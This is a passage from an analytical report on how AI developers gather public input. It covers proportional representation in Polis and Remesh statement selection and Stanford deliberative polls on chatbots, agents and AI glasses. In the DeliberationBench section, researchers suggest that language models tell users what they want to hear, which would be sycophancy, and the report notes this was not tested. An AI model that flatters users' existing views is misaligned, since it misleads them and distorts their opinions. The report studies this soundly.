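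The 38% may overstate how often lists violate the condition. The test is stricter than the condition, so a list can fail it and still meet the condition. The researchers used the test because checking the condition directly takes too much computation. Even plain approval counts passed in most of the problems. A list of popular statements can represent people quite well if opinion is not sharply divided.

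When voters are divided, the selection method makes a large difference. The researchers also combined votes from two Reddit forums at opposite ends of American politics, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments. When they selected the ten comments with the most approvals, about 60% of voters approved seven or more, and about 25% approved one or none. Proportional approval voting, using all the votes, reduced the share who approved seven or more to about 40%, but left fewer than 10% with one or none. The adaptive method produced similar results from only 20 votes per person.

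The predicted votes are the main weakness of the Polis tests. Software that predicts missing votes looks for patterns that many people share, so it probably makes participants look more alike than they are. It is most likely to be wrong about a view that only a few people hold, on a statement that few of them saw.

### What a popular platitude does to the guarantee

A list of statements can satisfy justified representation and still leave out a view that many participants hold. Suppose the list has ten places and includes "AI should be respectful", which 91% of participants approve. At most 9% approve none of the selected statements, too few to form a group of one tenth, so the list satisfies the condition whatever the other nine statements are. If everybody approves all ten, it also satisfies the extended condition. In both cases, the list could leave out the view that a model should answer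 every lawful question, even if a fifth of participants held it.

The public constitution of 2023 may well satisfy justified representation, because its statements were so popular that very few participants can have rejected all of them. Yet it left out the distinctive views of those who wanted AI to prioritise marginalised communities or to put individual liberty first.

Before running their tests on Polis data, Halpern and colleagues removed every statement that more than 60% of participants approved, because nearly universal statements make the conditions trivial to meet. They suggest that organisers might do the same to learn about opinions beyond the uncontroversial ones. This makes sense for summarising a debate, but it would have removed every statement in the public constitution, since each needed well over 60% approval in both groups.

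A gentler approach is to give such statements less weight. Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Probably Approximately Consensus*, argue that agreement means more on subjects people actually debate. Their example of an uninformative statement is that most progress on AI has come from universities, which everybody might accept without caring about it. They measure a subject's importance by how many statements participants write about it, which would favour talkative majorities over a small group with one concern. *The Structure of Bridging* suggests that people or language models could rate how substantial each statement is, though the raters would then influence the result.

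Statements can win broad approval without being vague. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* compared the ambiguity of statements with their support across opinion groups and found no significant link in any of four Polis datasets. The paper suggests that concrete solutions acceptable to both sides may matter more. Four datasets can't rule out a modest effect, and a clear statement can still be a platitude. But the finding counts against dismissing every popular statement as empty.

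The condition is weak in two other ways. It requires only that one member of a group approve something on the list. If ten people share a concern and one of them also likes a popular statement, the other nine can end up with nothing. It also ignores disagreement, so a list can count as representing a group and still include a principle that everyone in the group detests. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) studies rules that let voters use their influence either to elect or to block. Under such rules, a group may waste influence blocking something that had no chance anyway. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses combining proportional representation with rewards for diversity, since niche statements may carry minority views.

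### Blocking and adding can conflict

No method can guarantee that every sizeable minority can both keep out what it rejects and get in something it wants. In the example with 51 and 49 people, justified representation requires at least one statement that the 49 approve. The 51 reject every statement the 49 approve, so giving each group a veto would exclude all of these statements.

The table shows what different rules do with that example if each side has ten statements and its members rank all twenty in the same order.

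| Rule | Accepted from the majority's ten | Accepted from the minority's ten |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals, ten places | 10 | 0 |
| Group-aware consensus of at least 0.723 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional approval voting, ten places | 5 | 5 |
| Basic proportional veto | 1 | 0 |

The proportional veto leaves only one statement, the one among the majority's ten that the minority minds least. Moulin proved that if minorities have any more blocking power than this, in some cases no statement survives. Group-aware consensus goes well beyond his limit because an opinion group of any size can block every statement, so it can produce an empty list when people are deeply divided.

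A developer can learn what the minority wants only from the list with five statements from each side. That list is also the hardest to train a model on, because some of its principles may contradict one another.

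## What records of past votes show

Group-aware consensus protects a minority only if the software identifies it as an opinion group and enough people vote on the statements that matter to it. Records of past conversations show how often these conditions are in doubt. Polis organisers can publish anonymised votes from a conversation, and Gelauff searched the web for these files and found usable data from 271 conversations. The main analysis covered 119 of them and excluded the rest because they had fewer than 100 voters, no clear start and end, or some other problem.

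The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and about 10,400 votes, and ran for 11 days. The 119 conversations are not a random sample. They include only those whose organisers made the data public, and one Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of them.

### How stable the opinion groups are

Polis reported two opinion groups in three quarters of the conversations. To check this, Gelauff reran the same clustering steps on the final votes with the same settings, but started from scratch instead of building on earlier results. Of the 112 conversations that could be compared, 70 had the same number of groups as Polis had reported, 33 had more, and 9 had fewer.

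| Opinion groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated from the final votes (112) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

Polis never tests for a single group, so the first row is not evidence that the public usually splits into two camps. Twelve recalculated conversations reached the maximum of five groups, and some of them might fit a higher number.

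Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers of groups are more accurate. Most of the changes were increases, though, which matters for minorities because dividing people into more groups gives smaller groups a veto. If the reported numbers are too low, Polis has been merging people with distinct views into larger groups where others outvote them. One possible cause is that Polis starts with very few votes and is slow to adopt a new number of groups, but Gelauff did not test this explanation.

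Outsiders can't settle the matter by repeating the original calculation, because each of Polis's calculations builds on the one before and the published files omit the intermediate results. The files also omit the times of the calculations and the times at which moderators accepted and rejected statements. They do include the time of every vote and, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, the group to which Polis assigned each participant. Random variation in the software is a lesser obstacle. When Gelauff repeated the grouping from six random starting points in each of 180 conversations, the results were identical in 97.8% of cases.

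The files also don't label meta-statements, which organisers can add to describe the voter ("I currently own a cat"). The calculation needs these labels because Polis ignores meta-statements when it forms groups. According to *valency_anndata.datasets.aufstehen*, the documentation for a dataset from a 2018 conversation among more than 33,000 Germans, the official export omits the labels, so the dataset's compilers had to get them from Polis separately. Gelauff also found several bugs in the code and could not recover the reported groups "in any meaningful way".

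This instability could hide a minority view. Whether dissenters can block a statement depends on how voters are grouped, and in 42 of 112 conversations even the number of groups depended on the history of the calculation. In the other 70, the number of groups matched, but their members may have differed.

Yet people who report on these conversations often present the number of groups as a finding about the public. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, write that Polis identified five opinion groups in a 2024 consultation in Taiwan on regulating AI. Only 104 people voted, so the groups averaged about 21 members. The organisers used the groups and the most divisive statements to plan an in-person discussion. This use is fairly safe because people at a meeting can object to a division that makes no sense to them.

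### What routing does to unpopular statements

Polis's routing gives higher priority to statements that people agree with, and Gelauff calculates that this advantage grows with the number of votes. If two statements separate participants equally well, but one has received only agreements and the other only disagreements, the first has 121 times the priority of the second after ten votes each and 961 times after 30. The software gets the figure of 961 by squaring the ratio between the statements' smoothed agreement rates, which are 31/32 and 1/32 after 30 votes.

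A statement that a real minority supports loses much less priority. Other things being equal, a statement with 20% agreement has a ninth of the priority of one with 80% agreement after each has received ten votes, and about a thirteenth after 30. The ratio never falls below a sixteenth. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* says that any accepted statement may appear to any participant at any time.

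Small minorities are more at risk, because a statement's first few votes can misrepresent its support. Polis gives new statements a large bonus, so nearly all of them collect some votes early. But if 8% of participants hold a view, there is a 43% chance that none of the first ten people to vote on a statement expressing it will agree. The statement then appears to have no support beyond its author's automatic vote in favour, and Polis rarely shows it again, so most people who share the view may never see it.

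This could plausibly hide a minority view, but the records do not show how often it does. They do show that 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Among statements written by participants, 84% won a majority, compared with 70% of the seed statements that organisers had written beforehand. Gelauff can't tell whether participants naturally write things that others accept or feel pressure to do so after seeing many popular statements. In either case, seed statements are an important source of disagreement, and an organiser who writes only mild ones will probably learn less about what divides people.

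Researchers may be able to use the bug that gave all statements equal priority from March 2025 to July 2026 to estimate how much of this pattern comes from routing. If routing explains the high rate of agreement, the rate should be lower in conversations from that period. They could also check whether unpopular statements received more votes during those months than before.

Gelauff proposes using the error as a natural experiment but has not done so. Someone would first have to find out which conversations ran on the faulty version, which is difficult because organisers can run their own copies of the software. The results would also be less reliable than those of a real experiment, because the topics and organisers of conversations changed over the years too.

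The evidence is weaker about the automatic vote that counts every author as agreeing with their own statement. Gelauff predicted each author's opinion of their new statement from their earlier votes, using the correlation between other people's votes on the earlier statements and on the new one. Authors would probably have disagreed with their own statement in 18.5% of the 6,980 cases with enough data. Some people may submit a view they reject to see how others react. But the predictions are uncertain, and on average they were slightly more favourable for authors' own statements than for the statements those authors voted on next. A single mistaken vote also has little effect unless very few other people vote on the statement.

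### Rejected statements and unfinished lists

Organisers can remove a view much more directly, by rejecting the statement that expresses it. In 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, though a few large conversations account for much of that total. In 48 of the conversations, participants tended to get through nearly all the statements, and the median organiser rejected 14%. The other 64 were open-ended, with more statements than most people could finish, and the median organiser rejected 30%. Moderators of the 2023 vote on AI principles were stricter still, cutting the submissions by about three quarters.

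Organisers made no decision on a further sixth of submissions. About half of the organisers required approval before a statement could appear, so other participants in those conversations never saw the undecided statements. Fewer than half of all submitted statements received a vote from another participant. Polis does not tell authors whether an organiser accepted their statement.

Many submissions are duplicates or nonsense, so high rejection rates do not prove that organisers suppress minorities. The Computational Democracy Project's *Extremism* advises organisers not to remove opinions just because they find them extreme. Some statements collect votes before an organiser rejects them, which provides some evidence on whether organisers follow this advice. Gelauff compared 1,212 of these statements with accepted ones that had the same number of votes in the same conversation. Agreement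 with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower, mostly because more people passed. Disagreement was not significantly higher.

This is what one would expect if organisers mainly remove unclear or irrelevant statements, but it is only mildly reassuring. People may also vote "pass" on a specialised concern they know nothing about, and most of the roughly 17,000 statements that organisers rejected had too few votes for this comparison.

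Lack of time may be a bigger obstacle than moderation. The median participant spent just under four minutes voting, both in conversations people could finish and in open-ended ones, and only about 8% of participants returned for a second session. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in the conversations people could finish but only 15% in the open-ended ones, about the same share as in the 2023 vote on AI principles.

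Such low completion makes a small minority hard to detect. The median open-ended conversation had about 470 participants and 208 statements. If 5% of the participants share an uncommon view, that is about 24 people. If each of them votes on a random 15% of the statements, only three or four of the 24 will vote on any given one. Any two of them will have voted on about five of the same statements:

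0.15 × 0.15 × 208 ≈ 4.7

Polis has to identify the 24 as a group from these few votes. If people nearly finished a conversation with 85 statements, two participants would have voted on more than 70 of the same ones. Low completion is the clearest way in the records that a minority can go undetected, and it can happen without any bias by the organiser or the software.

Polis normally excludes participants with fewer than seven votes when it forms groups, and at least a quarter of participants cast six or fewer in their first session. They may have left because nothing on the list mattered to them or because they were busy.

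People also took about 10% longer to vote on a statement when they disagreed with the majority than when they agreed. Someone who often dissents might therefore cast slightly fewer votes in the same four minutes, though Gelauff did not measure this.

A shorter list would help participants finish, but it may leave out an uncommon view. Organisers can't rely on people to work through a longer list either. Across the collection, conversations with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per participant.

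### Different selection rules applied to the same votes

After the voting ends, someone still has to choose which statements to keep. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compares several ways of doing so. It uses discussions on Remesh in which representative samples of Americans answered questions about protests. For each of six questions, between 105 and 307 people wrote an opinion and voted on some of the other participants' opinions.

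The simplest rule in the comparison picks the opinions with the most approvals. A bridging rule, which Remesh uses, scores each opinion by its approval in the political group that supports it least and picks those with the highest scores. A diversity rule picks opinions whose voting patterns differ as much as possible, so that every opinion resembles something on the list. Representation rules are designed to produce a list that satisfies justified representation or a stricter version of it.

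The stricter version rules out some disproportionate lists that justified representation allows. Suppose two of three people approve only statements A and B, while the third approves only C and D. A three-statement list of A, C and D satisfies justified representation, although one person gets two places and the other two people share one.

Balanced justified representation requires assigning each participant to one selected statement, with people spread as evenly as possible across the statements. With n participants and k places, any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement must include someone who approves their assigned statement. A list of A, B and C passes, but a list of A, C and D fails because one of the first two people has to be assigned to C or D. A single popular platitude can no longer satisfy the condition for everyone, but a list of ten platitudes still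 can if everybody approves all ten.

The researchers judged each list on representation, consensus, coverage and redundancy. They counted a person as unrepresented if that person approved of nothing on the list. To measure consensus, they took each selected opinion's approval in the political group that supported it least, then used the highest of these figures. They measured coverage by how much the most neglected opinion differed from everything selected, and redundancy by how much of the list nearly repeated something else on it.

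No rule did best on every measure. Choosing the most popular opinions tended to cover the range of opinion worst, and on the two most controversial questions it left at least as many people unrepresented as choosing at random. Bridging left fewer people out and produced the most consensus, while the diversity rule had the best coverage and the least repetition. When the list was very short, the representation rules generally left the fewest people out and produced about as much consensus as choosing the most popular opinions. On somewhat longer lists, the diversity rule sometimes represented more people than the representation rules did, although it does not guarantee representation to any group, however large.

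The researchers' own algorithm combines balanced representation with a preference for dissimilar opinions, and it did best at representing people when the list had two or three places. It defines similarity very loosely, counting two opinions as near-duplicates unless more than 80% of participants voted differently on them. However, it did better than the plain balanced rule at every threshold the researchers tried.

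Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) had already studied the same discussions in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, which gives exact figures for lists of eight opinions. They first made sure that a list satisfied justified representation, then filled the remaining places with the most popular or the highest-bridging opinions. The table shows the percentage of participants who approved none of the opinions on the list.

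| Question | Most popular | Most popular, with justified representation | Bridging | Bridging, with justified representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How personal experience shaped views on the right to assemble | 16% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| What makes a protest appropriate | 25% | 8% | 28% | 9% |
| What makes a protest inappropriate | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Reasons for not attending protests | 14% | 4% | 17% | 3% |
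| How to limit inappropriate protests | 12% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| How to protect appropriate protests | 15% | 3% | 13% | 0% |

Bridging did little better than popularity here, and on two questions it left more people out. An essay version of *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* suggests this may be because the opinions that score well with left, centre and right all appeal to the same kind of people in each group, such as moderates. People who are a minority in every political group can then go unrepresented. A developer therefore can't assume that a bridging score will protect minorities, even when the political groups are sensibly chosen.

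Representing more people lowered scores only slightly. Across all ten questions that Revel and colleagues analysed, lists that satisfied justified representation had about 5% fewer approvals than lists chosen only for approvals, and bridging scores about 6% lower than lists chosen only for bridging. But they prove that, in the worst case, requiring justified representation could leave a list of eight with as little as an eighth of the bridging score it could otherwise have.

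Meeting the condition required little sacrifice in practice because one or two opinions were enough to satisfy it on every question, which left at least six places for the highest-scoring ones. The condition is therefore weak, since it did not affect most of the list.

All these percentages depend mainly on votes that Remesh's software predicted. Both teams counted a predicted probability of agreement above 50% as approval and anything lower as disapproval. Suppose the software gives someone a 40% chance of approving each of eight opinions. That person counts as unrepresented, although they would have about a 98% chance of approving at least one if the eight chances were independent. The method can also overstate support, because it counts a 51% chance of approval as definite approval.

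Revel and colleagues also selected opinions with a program that ignores votes and scores text for qualities such as nuance and respect. Its lists left only about 5% of people unrepresented, far fewer than lists chosen by popularity or bridging. Thoughtful comments may appeal to many people. But the researchers mention that Remesh's software might predict more approval for longer comments, which also tend to score higher with the program, so the result could partly reflect the software's predictions rather than people's actual views.

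Another weakness of bridging and the consensus measure is that they require data on participants' politics. The Remesh participants placed themselves in one of five categories, from very liberal to very conservative. If those labels are missing or inaccurate, or if the important division is not political, the scores are less meaningful. The representation rules use only the votes, so they don't have this weakness.

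To check that its findings did not come from predicted votes, *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* repeated the comparison with data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom. About 200 people had discussed nine policy questions in small groups and voted on the opinions of everyone else in their group. The comparison used the 174 cases with exactly five people and five opinions. When the list had at least two places, the representation rules again left fewer people out than popularity did, and the balanced ones had better coverage and less repetition.

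With only one place to fill, choosing the most popular opinion did best. This is true by definition, since the opinion with the most approvals leaves the fewest people without one they approve of, though the researchers found it surprising.

The British data confirm that the advantage of representation rules can appear in real votes. They provide little evidence about small minorities, because one person is already 20% of a group of five. The public data also omitted political views, so the researchers could not test bridging or consensus.

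### People and causes missing from the records

Vote records contain nothing about people who never took part. Organisers decide who hears about a Polis conversation, and the published files usually contain little information about who took part. The Taiwanese consultation on AI, for example, collected no demographic data. Even the number of participants is uncertain, because Polis identifies people by browser cookies and may count someone who returns on another device as a new person. No selection rule can recover the opinions of people who did not vote or views that nobody wrote down. Only about 16% of participants in Gelauff's collection submitted a statement.

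The records are also poor evidence of causes. Participants finished more of the list when it was short, but organisers who keep a list short may also choose different subjects or invite different people. Gelauff argues that researchers could measure many such effects if the exports recorded what each participant saw and when organisers made their decisions.

The comparisons of selection rules have a similar limit, because the researchers applied the rules to old votes and no participant saw the resulting lists. Learning whether people would feel better represented by one list than by another requires randomly assigning them to see different lists. Venkat (2024) did this with summaries in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*.

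## Deliberative polls about AI

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed deliberative polling, the main alternative to clustering votes. He directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has used the method in several polls about AI. Meta and other technology companies helped organise most of these polls.

### How a deliberative poll works

Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe the method and the software that the lab now uses for it. A typical poll has six steps:

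1. Organisers recruit a sample of the population that is as close to random as they can manage, or balance it by traits such as age and education.
2. Participants answer a survey in which they rate a list of proposals, usually from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
3. They receive briefing materials with arguments for and against the proposals. An advisory committee has checked these for balance.
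4. They discuss the proposals in small groups. Moderators express no opinions of their own, and nobody asks the group to reach agreement.
5. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in front of all the participants.
6. Participants answer the survey again.

Stronger designs add a control group that answers both surveys but receives no briefing and joins no discussion. Opinions can change between the surveys for other reasons, and the control group shows by how much.

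Fishkin claims that the second survey shows what the whole public would think if everyone could consider the issue under "good conditions". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that this opinion is hypothetical, because most of the public never gets the briefing or the discussion. A company can't cite such a poll as evidence of what its users think today.

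The AI polls took place by video on a Stanford platform with automated moderation. The software manages the speaking queue and privately encourages quiet participants to talk, sometimes by suggesting an argument the group has hardly discussed. Gelauff and colleagues cite an experiment in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet in person, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on this platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats.

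Not all participants regard the software as neutral. After a 2025 forum on AI glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that more than 90% of American participants thought the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Those who agreed may have been thinking of the platform's prompts.

### What the results contain

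A deliberative poll gives the average rating of each of the organisers' proposals before and after discussion, along with the shares of people for and against it. Unlike Polis, it doesn't use an algorithm to find groups of participants or have participants write proposals.

Publishing the percentage of participants who support each proposal makes a minority opinion harder to overlook. If 16% support a proposal, the results show 16%, whereas on Polis those people's influence depends on how the software groups them. But the published percentages do not show whether the same people are in the minority on one proposal after another, which could only be found by analysing the individual answers.

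Averages can also hide a change. One proposal at the forum on glasses was that the glasses should work out what to record but ask the wearer's permission first. Its average rating hardly moved, from 5.57 to 5.61, but discussion had helped people form opinions both for and against it. The share with no opinion fell from 15% to 4%, while support rose from 41% to 46% and opposition from 29% to 33%.

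### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta asked members of the public what principles should guide chatbots. The 1,545 participants lived in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and each country's group deliberated separately over a weekend. According to Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, the polling firm YouGov recruited them from opt-in panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, and a third of them expressed interest. Most of those were invited, and 39% of the people invited took part. Another 1,108 interested people formed the control group.

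Opinion shifted most on whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations to improve their experience, even without informing them. The table shows the change in average rating on the 0 to 10 scale.

| Country | Change among participants | Change in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
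| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

More than a third of the American change also occurred among people who never attended, who may have heard news about AI or thought more about the question after the first survey. The rest is still a real shift. Support among American participants fell from 44% to 34%. Support for a version in which the chatbot informs users and lets them see and delete their history rose from 67% to 78% in the United States and from 75% to 88% in Spain.

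The control group can also make results misleading. The second-largest effect was in Germany, on whether chatbots should take information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. The two groups' changes differed by 1.01 points, but over half of that came from the control group, whose average fell by 0.53. The German control group was also a poor match for the participants, having disagreed with them on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum began. In each of the other three countries, the two groups disagreed on only one to three proposals.

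Chang and colleagues compared opinions on 36 proposals in each of four countries and found a statistically significant effect in 30 of the 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but it had no detectable effect in most comparisons. The lab argues that unchanged opinions are also informative, because participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments.

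Countries disagreed most about personal data. After deliberation, 65% of participants in Brazil but only 32% in Germany favoured chatbots that use people's online activity to personalise conversations. Spain was the only country where support for humanlike chatbots rose sharply, from 38% to 54%. A single set of rules for all four countries would have gone against the majority in at least one of them.

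Views also differed within countries. Roughly 60% of German men and 35% of German women thought chatbots should be able to say things some people find offensive, and discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In the United States, people under 45 were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older people to several proposals about using chatbots in relationships, and that gap narrowed only slightly. In Brazil, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 points to 14.

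These breakdowns give little information about demographic minorities. Chang and colleagues compared people by gender, age, education and use of chatbots, but not by ethnicity or disability, although YouGov had used race to weight the American sample. Some of the groups they did compare were tiny. They report that Spaniards with only a primary education were 30 to 40 points less likely than others to want consistent and predictable answers, but this group made up only 1% to 1.5% of the Spanish sample, or about four to six people.

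### Later polls on agents, glasses and decision-making software

The lab has since held polls on newer products and on regulation.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| October 2025 | Rules for decision-making software | United States | 254 |
| November 2025 | AI agents, with six companies | India, United States | 503 |
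| November 2025 | AI glasses | India, United States | 550 |

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) explains that the lab recruited separate samples in the five countries of the 2024 forum, along with a control group of 1,033. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, provided the agents disclosed this and users had control. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own in ways people could not see. Participants also preferred agents tailored to their region or culture over standardised ones.

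Attitudes to AI itself varied a good deal between these countries. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 77% to 89% in Nigeria and from 76% to 88% in Turkey. In South Africa it barely moved, from 63% to 64%.

Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the 2025 forum on agents, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the results. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial tasks, but became more open to these if the user had to give final approval. Participants in both countries again favoured culturally tailored agents. They wanted the agent to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language. Asking would help anyone whose customs differ from those of most people nearby.

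The poll on decision-making software covered proposals in a Colorado law on AI in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado sample is too small for precise estimates. Even if it were perfectly random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

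The lab has published detailed results for the 319 Americans at the forum on glasses. Three proposals moved a long way:

- Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules on AI glasses rose from 63% to 80%.
- Support for having no rules at all about their use in public fell from 36% to 24%.
- Opposition to glasses that are always processing their surroundings and decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%.

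About half of that last increase matches a fall in the number of people with no opinion. Only 2 points match a fall in support, so the discussion seems to have persuaded more undecided people than supporters.

These shifts may overstate the effect of the discussion. The lab's report compares the participants with the control group only at the start of the event, so it doesn't show how much opinion would have changed without the discussion.

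Discussion also seems to have narrowed some differences between groups and widened others. Urban, suburban and rural Americans differed significantly on ten proposals beforehand and on two afterwards, while the number of proposals on which people with different levels of education differed significantly rose from one to seven. The evidence for both changes is weak, because the lab found no significant differences when it compared the groups in pairs.

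### What the companies did with the results

Broxmeyer (2024) writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using public input was "very real".

It is hard to check how much influence the participants had. Meta writes that the findings inform its products and policies, sometimes over a long period. Its overview of the programme gives one concrete example, mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in virtual worlds. The tool came from a forum about bullying in virtual reality, not from one about AI models.

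Companies also tend to emphasise findings that suit them. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the five countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", and links this to the company's plans for "personal superintelligence". Meta does mention that people wanted transparency and control, but participants who supported personalisation only on those conditions might not recognise their opinion in the main conclusion.

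After the forum with six companies, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of the company's "key focus areas". *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, quotes this as a sign of the forum's value. The evidence would be stronger if a company named a plan it had dropped because of the participants. The lab announced another forum for 2026 with more companies.

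### Deliberation as a standard for language models

Researchers have also used deliberative polls to judge AI models. Language models can change people's political opinions, which is harmless if the model corrects a misunderstanding but worrying if it manipulates the user. These cases are hard to tell apart when people disagree about which opinions are right. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using past deliberative polls as the standard for judging a model's influence. If a conversation with a model moves people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, they treat this as a sign that the influence is benign.

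They took 65 proposals on twelve topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six of the topics came from the American part of Meta's forum on chatbots, and the others concerned elections, climate, taxes and benefits. They then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, had a text conversation with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, while the rest talked to it about travel, to test whether chatting with a model about an unrelated subject would have the same effect.

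About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average change on each proposal tended to follow the change in the deliberative polls, on both the chatbot and the political questions. Changes among people who had talked about travel showed no such relationship. The six models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Scout, had very similar effects, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of conversation quality.

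Unlike the polls, conversations with models did not bring people closer together. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the 0 to 10 scale in the original polls but was practically unchanged after the conversations. The overall spread of opinion (the standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that models tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but did not test this.

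The benchmark assumes that a change of mind after deliberation is usually a good one. Hewitt and colleagues defend this by arguing that the process favours no party, that participants learn about the subject, and that they change their minds for reasons they accept. The assumption is a plausible starting point, and deliberation surely provides better evidence of healthy influence than a model's popularity with its users.

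But the assumption can fail in individual cases. If the briefing left out a good argument and a model supplied it, the model might move people in the opposite direction from the poll and score worse because it was more informative. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend investigating large differences one at a time. They also advise against training models to match the polls.

The standard also goes out of date. Half of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives before Meta's 2023 forum, but only 38% did before the 2025 forum on glasses. People who start with different opinions and knowledge may respond differently to the same discussion.

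The benchmark's main weakness for opinion minorities is that it compares average changes. A model could match the average perfectly while pushing a small group away from views its members would have kept after a fair discussion. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar relationship separately among supporters of each party and among people with different initial opinions, which is reassuring about large groups. A narrower spread of opinion is also ambiguous, since it could mean that people found common ground or that those with unusual views gave in to the others.

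### Who decides what people can choose

Participants in a deliberative poll can give majority support only to options the organisers wrote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* links this to an older sociological criticism of opinion polls, that they partly create public opinion by demanding answers to questions somebody framed. Discussion can make the answers more thoughtful, but it doesn't change the questions.

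Companies have a large say in what these polls ask. Meta looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad, and it develops the briefing materials with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and outside experts. It also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. The lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes a forum involving several companies as a way to get feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering". Outsiders, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked that forum's briefing for balance and accuracy. Such checks protect against one-sided arguments about a question, but they don't ensure that every important question is included. In 2023, participants rated several proposals about using personal data to improve or personalise a chatbot. None of the 36 proposals in the comparison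 with the control group mentioned using the data for advertising, the source of most of Meta's revenue.

The forum on glasses shows how a fixed list of survey proposals can fail a demographic minority. In discussion, participants generally opposed glasses that record without being prompted, but they supported an exception for people with disabilities. For instance, glasses that process their surroundings without constantly asking permission could describe a scene to a blind wearer. The survey offered three general rules, which participants rated separately, and no proposal for such an exception.

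| Proposal | Support after deliberation |
|---|---|
| The glasses are always processing and decide when to record | 16% |
| The glasses decide what to record but ask permission first | 46% |
| The user controls when the glasses process and record | 86% |

A company that looked only at these figures would adopt the third rule for everybody, even though participants had thought of an exception that would be better for some users. The exception is on record because the lab summarised the discussions in its report. On Polis, somebody could have submitted it as a statement for the others to vote on.

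Participants in a deliberative poll write the questions for the experts, so a minority can at least raise its concern with the panel. Even this may be difficult if the concern comes up in only one small group. Gelauff and colleagues describe a method for combining similar questions from different groups into "Superquestions", which probably favours concerns that many groups share.

Organisers must keep the original proposals the same in both surveys to measure changes of opinion and compare them with a control group's, but they could add some of the participants' own proposals to the final survey. Those would have no earlier ratings for comparison, but a developer could learn how many people supported them.

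A fixed list can also include concerns that few participants would raise. In Meta's 2023 forum, participants considered whether chatbots should present the views of a user's national organisations regardless of how those organisations treat marginalised groups. Only 39% of Americans supported this after deliberation. A version that excluded views that are inconsistent with human rights or marginalise some groups had 62% support. On an open platform, a participant or organiser would have had to think of each proposal and write it, and most Polis participants write no proposals.

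The briefing gives minorities another advantage. Meta's forums use groups of eight to ten people. If 5% of the public holds a view, there is about a 60% chance that nobody in a random group of ten holds it (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Most groups would therefore hear the argument for that view only if the briefing included it or an expert raised it. Polis, by contrast, gives participants a statement without any argument for it.

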